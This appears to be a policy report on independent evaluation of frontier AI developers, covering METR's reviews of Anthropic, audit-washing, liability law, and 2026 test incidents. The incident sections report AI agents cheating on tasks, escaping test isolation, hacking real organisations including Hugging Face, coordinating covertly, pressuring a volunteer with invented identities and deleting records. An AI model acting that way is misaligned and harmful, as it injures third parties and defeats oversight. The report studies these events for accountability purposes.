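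The public sentence was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic suspected the true figure was lower. But a reader would not have guessed how close the company thought it was to a threshold in its own policy. METR could point this out because it had read both versions and could publish its disagreement. This is the clearest example of an outside review exposing a developer, though the disclosure came only on November 5, about three months after the report.

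### How fast was Anthropic moving?

On the same day, METR published a much larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

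The main public measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
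| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, which matter at least as much. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. To explain the lower figure across all developers, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

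METR's team was not unanimous, and its estimate applied only to well-specified tasks. The team guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Anthropic's employees did not agree on an answer. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the company's speed-up.

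The table alone isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of two. METR relied on further evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. According to Brinsa, METR said this left readers depending on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". In its 2025 review, METR defended Anthropic's redactions, but this time it only reported the company's reasons for them.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them, saying the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. In the remarks that Brinsa reports, McCandlish accepted an uncomfortable finding and had to justify the company's decision to withhold the evidence, rather than using METR as cover.

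The finding also reached a general audience. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That sentence left out the wide uncertainty range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Caveats evidently also get dropped when a finding is awkward for a developer, so a missing caveat does not by itself show that someone was trying to protect the company.

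### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did this work. It filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must submit before such a sale, on October 26. Over the next two weeks it changed what it told investors about the acceleration:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | Anthropic warns that it may fail to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
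| November 2 | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| November 9 | Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold |
| November 10 | It tells investors that it has determined that it has met the threshold |

Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress. Anthropic told investors that it based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a line saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

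Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold five days after METR found that the company had understated its acceleration. The timing doesn't prove that METR's findings prompted the declaration. Anthropic had already told investors on November 2, before METR had published anything, that it might be about to meet the threshold. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks asking about this, which may have sharpened the company's thinking, but Anthropic could have reached the same view from its own data. It also had another reason to be careful, because investors can sue a company over misleading statements in this kind of filing. Even if METR didn't prompt the change, its findings would have made a reassuring statement harder to defend.

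A finding that a company's models are improving twice as fast raises a safety concern, but it may also be good news to potential investors. Anthropic therefore had less to lose from this finding than from, say, a report that its safeguards did not work. The criticism of the August report is better evidence that METR will publish what a developer doesn't want published, because investors are unlikely to welcome news that a company's public statements were less candid than its private ones.

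Others then used METR's work to press for more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the project or seen the unredacted report, so she was relying on what anyone could read. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and also suggested that Congress should subpoena the company to see the full report. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

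Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work at the threshold, use AI to look for threats from people and models inside the company, and report its progress, subject to external review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. On November 10, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of the determination. Anthropic had more to explain because of METR's work, but it still made the decision to carry on itself.

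Outsiders have few ways to check the explanation. The determination rests partly on forecasts of how future models will perform, and Anthropic had kept METR from publishing such forecasts, among other material. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them.

### The false-assurance argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic are unusually deep and unusually critical. People who worry about false assurance have in mind mild reviews by evaluators with limited access or too close a relationship with the developer. They argue that such a review can be worse than none, because it may reassure people who would otherwise know they had only the company's word, and it can let the company keep a bad practice while appearing responsible. Critics call this "audit-washing".

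Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, accuses the AI Evaluator Forum of encouraging developers to use outside reviews as cover. He found that an evaluator could satisfy AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, without being independent in any ordinary sense. The standard's check on employment doesn't cover people who recently worked for the developer, once consulted for it, or are waiting for a job offer from it. The standard barely addresses relatives and friends, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will lose it access next time.

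He illustrates this with a brother and sister who set up an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation, which the father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report.

The example is exaggerated, and loopholes in a standard don't show that any particular evaluation was dishonest. But the label "independent" is valuable to a developer because most people won't look up what it means, and a weak standard makes the label easier to get.

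METR's record supports both readings. It has an interest in keeping its access to Anthropic, yet within six months it published two reviews that must have been unwelcome to the company. That counts against the idea that evaluators stay silent to keep their access. But in both its 2025 sabotage review and its November 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk was low while criticising the reasoning or the wording. It may have been right both times. An evaluator that wanted to keep both its independence and its access might also get into the habit of criticising arguments while accepting conclusions, and an outsider without the evidence would have trouble telling which explanation was correct.

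The same objection applies to the unpublished US review framework. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that outsiders don't know who the evaluators are or whether they are competent, so the framework gives no real assurance to people who worry about AI safety.

Supporters of outside review reply that without it, nobody would check what developers report about themselves. An honest outsider can improve on that without being perfectly independent. In the case of the August report, without METR the public would have had only the sentence saying that the acceleration was not yet by a factor of two, and no way of learning that Anthropic privately thought it might be.

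This is a strong argument for reviews like METR's, but not for shallow ones. An article in Fortune (2026) expresses hope that verification could become a "trusted signal" that someone other than the company has evaluated a system, and that insurers could use it to price the risk. But such a signal doesn't show what the evaluator found. An insurer with money at stake would read the report and might charge more after a bad one, while members of the public will often see only that there was a test.

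Deep audits take time and skilled people. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), *Frontier AI Auditing* mainly argues that a credible audit requires deep and secure access to non-public information. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, now heads AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. But *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that there are not enough qualified people to staff such a demanding system. If every developer wants an outside review before there are enough reviewers, many will get a quick one.

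The false-assurance argument also depends on how people respond to a review, which can't be learned from evaluators' reports. Researchers could test this by describing the same accident to randomly assigned groups and asking how much blame the developer deserves. They would tell one group that independent experts had tested the model and found nothing unusual, another that the experts had warned the developer, and a third nothing about testing. If the first group blamed the developer less than the third did, outside testing would have worked as cover. The second group's answers would show how much a developer risks by inviting an evaluator who might find a problem.

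## Who answers when the testing itself causes harm?

Testing can cause harm before a model is released. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or organisations. All three had been measuring how well the models could hack, so they had given the models hacking exercises with some safeguards switched off. The people affected had not bought the models or agreed to the tests. When an outside evaluator runs such a test on a developer's model, either the evaluator or the developer could be at fault, and each can blame the other.

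### Three tests that reached real systems

OpenAI ran its test without an outside evaluator. While looking for ways to cheat on the exercise, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. According to OpenAI, the models obtained credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. OpenAI (2026) also found that the models had used other people's accounts on four other services.

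Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. After an alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff worked out the connection. They told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

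OpenAI had received warnings before the break-in. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from the same kind of test, and OpenAI's on-call staff advised that it could continue. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected software offline and made repairs, but it resumed the tests on July 7. The break-in began four days later. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

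OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 runs. All three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for several developers. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open, and they attacked real organisations. One model got into a company's database. Another put harmful software online, and 15 outside systems ran it. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

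UK AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the volunteer who reviewed contributions. The reviewer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

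| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the environment | OpenAI | Irregular | UK AISI |
| Who removed safeguards | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI, as the developers allowed |
| Who detected the problem | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on July 19 | Anthropic, July 23–24 (fourth incident in August) | UK AISI, July 28 |
| Who told those affected | OpenAI, July 20 | Anthropic, from July 27 | UK AISI, by August 4 |
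| Who investigated | OpenAI with the security firm CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood Research | Anthropic and Irregular; METR engaged | UK AISI; METR review planned |
| Who accepted responsibility | OpenAI, for its models' actions and some missed signals | Anthropic, for the repairs; Irregular, for an oversight in naming the target | UK AISI, in part, for its test design |

### Accepting the repairs

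Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This falls short of accepting full responsibility, because it covers only the fixes and "as if" implies that the responsibility was shared. In the same sentence, Anthropic said that many factors contributed and appealed to a "blameless postmortem culture", an engineering practice of reviewing failures without looking for a culprit so that everyone will speak candidly. Elsewhere in the post, it attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

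A company can accept the repair work by promising to change its systems, accept fault by saying that it failed to do something it should have done, or accept liability by agreeing that it legally owes the victims compensation. Anthropic clearly accepted the repair work and went some way towards accepting fault. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, it called the incidents partly "a failure of operational security" and admitted that its earlier security work had missed third-party evaluations above all. It had offered to help the affected organisations repair the damage, but did not promise them compensation in either post.

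It makes sense to take on the repairs before settling who was at fault, because an argument with a contractor could leave a dangerous test environment unfixed for weeks. But outsiders still need an explanation of who failed to do what, and the two companies' accounts are hard to combine.

Irregular said little at first. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) thanked Anthropic for its transparency and said that Irregular was still investigating. In August, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* said that its engineers had picked a fictional company name that matched a real web domain. It attributed this to "human oversight". It also said that internet access had been "unintentionally made available", but did not say who had left it open. The same scenario had affected several of Irregular's customers. OpenAI was one of them,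 according to a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

Irregular also pointed out that the real site lacked several common security measures, so most frontier models could have exploited it easily. Even if that is true, the company's weak security does not mean it agreed to take part in a test.

The two companies also described the instructions differently. Irregular said the instructions gave the model the internal addresses where it would find its target, and that the models that went elsewhere had not been told to. Anthropic wrote that none of the instructions stated which systems were in scope. They could both be right, because telling a model where to look does not forbid it to look elsewhere. Irregular's account puts more of the fault on the models, and therefore on Anthropic, while Anthropic's puts more on the instructions, though Anthropic had called those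 instructions its own.

UK AISI accepted fault more directly. It had deliberately opened the internet connection so that agents could download the tools they needed. It wrote that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited the judgment quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the task also made it appear impossible to complete within the rules. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute added in its technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The institute has long disclaimed responsibility for release decisions, but that disclaimer does not cover this case, because the harm came from its own decision about how to run a test.

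### Anthropic's second account

In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools.) On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that judgment, writing that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now identified two faults in the models themselves, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on and a willingness to cause harm to complete a task.

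Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise that recreated parts of the incident, it would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The July post had described it as somewhat reassuring that a research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. That model continued its attack in most of the reruns, which suggested that the original outcome was partly luck.

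In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, it added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

This second account moves some of the fault towards Anthropic, because a contractor can share the blame for an open connection but only Anthropic trained the models. It also makes it harder to agree with Irregular that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. Irregular still shares the fault, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. The harm required both the faulty environment and the models' recklessness, so neither company can fully explain it by blaming the other.

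Anthropic published this assessment voluntarily, and it made the company look worse. But the public got both versions from the company that trained the models, removed the safeguards and kept the records.

### METR's investigations and their terms

METR and Redwood Research published an outside account of the OpenAI case on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had worked out how to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible as set. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but the exercise's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires.

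OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and asked METR to also examine whether the exercise itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

A lawyer for Hugging Face would want to know those things first. METR's study covered June 27, when OpenAI's staff let the test continue, but judging their response was not part of METR's task. The public therefore depends on OpenAI for an account of that decision.

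METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. METR reported that, apart from the removals noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also disclosed that its staff had worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators after serious incidents, and that this concern had affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

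Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, though the two can extend it, and gives METR wide access to records, including some from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement covers the four incidents in Irregular's environment but not the one at UK AISI. In August, UK AISI was still settling the scope of a separate review with METR. In early December, METR's home page listed its OpenAI investigation but no report on either of the other cases.

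A review of UK AISI would also be delicate for METR, which has the institute's support and describes itself as its partner.

### Claims and the duty to tell

None of the published accounts mentions a lawsuit, a fine or a compensation payment in any of the three cases. The parties may have settled some claims privately. Hugging Face also has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which gave it access to a restricted programme for security teams. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. The general law of negligence would largely determine whether an evaluator owes anything to a stranger injured by its test.

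The injured party first has to find out what happened. Lowenstein Sandler noted that the party that caused the harm also held the main evidence. Suppose Larkfield's evaluator, rather than a criminal group, had accidentally shut down the hospital's computers during a test. The hospital would have no contract with Larkfield or the evaluator, and might never have heard of the evaluator. It would know that its computers had failed, but Larkfield or the evaluator would have the records explaining why. The organisations affected by Anthropic's January incident could not have learned the cause from Anthropic until at least August, because Anthropic didn't know either.

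The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. The article points out that such duties begin only when a company knows of an incident. Finding out can be expensive, as the 481 million transcripts suggest. A duty to give notice would therefore do little for victims without a duty to monitor, because a company could avoid giving notice by not checking its records.

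### Duties between developer and evaluator

The contract between Anthropic and Irregular is not public, so it may have assigned duties that one of them neglected. But the remedies they chose suggest that important duties were unwritten or unclear. Irregular plans to work with its customers on a clearer way to document each test's set-up and assumptions. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Either company could have checked the connection before the tests began, but neither knew that it was open.

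Each company could also easily leave monitoring to the other. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, which involve thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Nobody could have read all the simulation logs by hand in time, so one of the companies had to be responsible for automated monitoring that could stop a run.

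Written duties between organisations would not have been enough to prevent all three cases. OpenAI had no contractor, so a misunderstanding with one cannot explain why it let its test continue after the June warning. UK AISI knew its connection was open because it had opened it. Both organisations needed better judgment about what the models might do, and monitoring that allowed earlier intervention.

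Under Anthropic's new practices, evaluators should block internet access by default and verify the block before every test. They should confirm that the exercise has a solution and monitor the model in real time. They should also phrase limits as instructions, because "You should not access the internet" is still a clear rule if someone has left the connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false. Anthropic follows the same practices internally and will work with evaluators on tests that need a connection.

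These practices make it easier to establish who failed to do what. They may also make it easier for Anthropic to blame an evaluator next time, because the evaluator takes on most of the listed duties while Anthropic still supplies a model without its usual safeguards. The published practices do not assign the duties to tell outsiders that a test has harmed them and to pay for the damage, though a contract could assign both.

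## How do courts treat a product that passed an outside test and then did harm?

A company whose product passed an outside test may still have to pay when the product hurts someone. American courts generally accept the test as evidence that the company took care, but rarely as a complete defence. No court has ruled on how an outside test of a frontier model affects its developer's liability. The closest cases involve other products, including heart catheters, breast implants and airliners.

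### Negligence and product liability

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The court therefore examines what the company knew, what it could have done, and what that would have cost. Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. Ausness (2014), in *Danger Is My Business*, quotes the basic American rule that a business that sells or distributes a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes. Under the strict form of this rule, the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

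American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective, according to CALI's *Design Defects*, a teaching text for law students. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative.

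Suppose the hospital sues Larkfield, the invented developer, over the shutdown of the hospital's computers. In a negligence claim, the hospital's lawyers would argue that a careful developer would have held the model back or protected it better. Under the risk-utility test, they would have to identify a specific safeguard, such as a monitor that cut off users who probed hospital networks, and show that it was practical.

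American courts might not treat AI models as products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about a chatbot app go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, but this was an early ruling by one trial court.

### The compliance rule

Breaking a legal safety standard usually counts as negligence in itself, but meeting the standard is only evidence of care. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, a law journal article, traces this rule to the courts' view that such standards set a minimum, so a careful company may have to do more. Critics wanted legislatures and courts to give compliance more weight, but the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, declined to do so.

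Another reason for the rule is that industry influence may have kept the standard weak. The University of Iowa textbook *Products Liability* presents lawsuits as the remedy when regulation is too lax to prevent harm. This concern is even stronger for frontier AI, because developers have a say in the scope, length and terms of most outside tests.

Most of these tests don't measure a model against a legal standard, so a court might treat them as an industry custom. Courts don't simply defer to custom either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly had none. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer can't defend itself just by showing that it tested as much as its competitors did.

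Voluntary standards can influence what a court considers reasonable. Kierans and colleagues argue that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework could therefore carry legal weight, although no law requires developers to follow it. If outside testing became normal, a developer that skipped it would have to explain why.

In some states, the jury may never hear about the test. Justice Mundy (2023), announcing the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's decision in a case about a scaffold, concluded that evidence of compliance with industry and government safety standards is inadmissible in strict product liability claims. Those claims are about whether the product was defective, and even a careful company can sell a defective product. Most states admit such evidence and let the jury decide how much weight to give it.

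### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Medical devices are an exception to the compliance rule. In 1996 a doctor put a Medtronic balloon catheter into Charles Riegel's diseased coronary artery and inflated it to ten atmospheres. The label set a limit of eight and warned against using the device in arteries like Riegel's. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, alleging faults in the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

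In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against the Riegels, who had sued over an injury from a Medtronic catheter. A 1976 federal statute forbids states to impose safety requirements on a medical device that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. In the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court first held that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had imposed federal requirements on the catheter by approving it, because Medtronic then had to make it almost exactly as approved. The Court then held that state negligence and product-defect law also imposes requirements, because a jury that awards damages in effect requires a different product.

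Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law in this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims that preemption can block, including negligence in designing, testing, making, labelling and selling the device. Patients can still sue on the ground that the company broke the federal requirements.

Twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed similar claims over a pacemaker that failed. The FDA had reviewed the pacemaker only under 510(k), a lighter procedure that checks whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already exempt from full approval. Crowell & Moring's *US Supreme Court Limits Lawsuits Against Medical Device Manufacturers* explains that this procedure creates no federal requirements specific to the device, so state law has none to contradict. According to the *Lohr* opinion,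 the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full application and about 20 on a 510(k) application. In 2005 the agency allowed 3,148 devices onto the market through 510(k) and fully approved 32.

Justice Scalia, who wrote the *Riegel* opinion, argued that a jury sees the patients a design harmed but not those it helped, so the jury may demand a safer but less effective device. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, found it "difficult to believe" that Congress would, without comment, take away injured patients' right to sue. Scalia replied that the clause in the statute took away that right.

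FDA approval would not have protected Medtronic without that clause. Congress wrote no equivalent for prescription drugs, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court let a patient sue over a warning label that the FDA had approved. Such clauses can protect manufacturers broadly, as in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, which the Court decided seven to two on June 25, 2026. Hjelmaas writes in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that people can't sue a pesticide maker under state law for leaving out a cancer warning if federal regulators approved the label without one. The law firm Dechert notes that the Court relied on *Riegel*, and that its reasoning extends to non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, whose statutes contain similar clauses.

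### Would a CAISI test block a lawsuit?

Applying these cases to CAISI takes some inference, but a voluntary test looks much more like the review in *Lohr* than the approval in *Riegel*, and in some ways it offers a developer even less:

| | Full FDA approval | 510(k) review | Voluntary CAISI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency decides | There is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | The device is substantially equivalent to an existing one | Nothing about whether to release the model |
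| Later changes | Need permission if they affect safety or effectiveness | Must leave the device substantially equivalent | No announced restriction |
| Preemption clause in a statute | Yes | Yes, but the review creates no requirements that trigger it | No |
| Effect on state-law claims | Blocks many | Does not block them | Probably does not block them |

A developer could still offer the test as ordinary evidence of care, at least for the national security risks that CAISI examined. However, the tested version may have lacked the released model's safeguards, and if the testing was classified, the developer might be unable to show a jury the results.

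A developer would have a better argument if the government had demanded a particular safeguard. Anthropic, for example, agreed to security commitments before the Commerce Department let Fable 5 return in the summer of 2026. If someone later sued Anthropic for not using a different safeguard, the company could argue that state law conflicted with a federal demand. But it would have to show that the commitments were binding and that it could not have complied with both them and state law. The Commerce Department had used export-control powers, which govern who may receive a technology and don't address liability for injuries. Executive Order 14409 doesn't help developers either, because it disclaims any licensing requirement. Congress could pass an AI law with a preemption clause, and states can write their own protections into laws on AI verification.

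### A test report as evidence against the developer

In a negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm. A dated report describing the danger can help prove this if the company received it before release. The company's decision to arrange the test can also be evidence, because a developer that invited experts to measure its model's hacking ability can hardly claim it never considered that criminals would use the model to hack.

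If the evaluator recommended a safeguard in the report and the developer left it out, the plaintiff could also present that safeguard as the reasonable alternative design that the risk-utility test requires. A company that knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway may have to pay punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as a punishment.

Plaintiffs have a good chance of getting an outside evaluator's report. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena them from outsiders, including evaluators. A confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent this, though a judge can limit who reads the documents. A company may try to protect a report by having its lawyers commission it, but this can fail. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank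 to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without a lawsuit. A developer would find it even harder to present a routine pre-release test as preparation for a lawsuit.

Plaintiffs in AI cases are already focusing on what developers knew. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings. The parents of a teenager who killed himself alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week. Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five developers on November 12, 2026, to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the non-profits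 cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. These allegations concern the companies' own conduct, but lawyers looking for warnings will also want evaluators' reports.

This gives developers a reason to avoid testing, or to ask for bad results orally so that there is no written record. But avoiding reports also has legal risks. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* advises manufacturers that records of safety evaluations can help convince a jury they did all they needed to. Kierans and colleagues likewise argue that documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. The argument is most convincing when the developer acted on what it learned. If Larkfield's evaluator had got around the model's safeguards in an afternoon and Larkfield had repaired them before release, the report would help its defence. If Larkfield had released the model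 unchanged, it might have been better off in court without the report, though the hospital could then have asked why it never tested the safeguards.

### Suing the evaluator: the PIP breast implants

An injured person may also sue the evaluator, especially if the manufacturer has no money left. This happened after Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with a cheap gel of its own instead of the approved one. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system and the implants' design file, which allowed PIP to sell them in Europe. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP 13 times between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. French regulators uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. By then it had sold nearly a million defective implants, and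 there were an estimated 400,000 victims.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what duties a certifier had. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also found that certification was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

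National courts then reached opposite results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, as DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reported. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that German courts dismissed such claims in more than 240 decisions, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed them.

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), upheld a finding that TÜV was at fault. In 2004, PIP made about 20,000 implants but bought none of the approved gel. It had hidden its purchases of unapproved gel but had not falsified its records for the approved gel, and TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. The judges considered the mismatch an obvious anomaly that called for a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only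 when they knew an audit was coming.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasises that French criminal courts had already found that PIP defrauded TÜV. TÜV was thus a victim of the fraud as well as partly responsible for its consequences.

The French litigation has been long and the awards modest:

- In February 2021, an appeal court admitted claims by 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional payment of €3,000 each for anxiety, or about €40 million in all, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected 6,205 other claims because the women's documents didn't establish that they had the certified model.
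- In February 2023, the same court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).
- In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but overturned other parts of the 2021 decision. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. A court in Lyon had to reconsider the matter.
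- In January 2024, a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British, according to Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal.

Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, cite two further rulings from 2024 in which the Cour de cassation held that the certifier could be liable.

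TÜV was easier to sue than METR or Apollo Research would be, because PIP needed TÜV's certificate to sell its implants and the certificate existed to protect patients. METR and Apollo don't certify models. But the French judges' reasoning also depended on what information the auditors had. An embedded evaluator who read a developer's training records and overlooked an obvious contradiction would be in a similar position to TÜV's auditors. Greater access could therefore make evaluators more liable than they would be after only three days with a finished model, when they would have less evidence to overlook.

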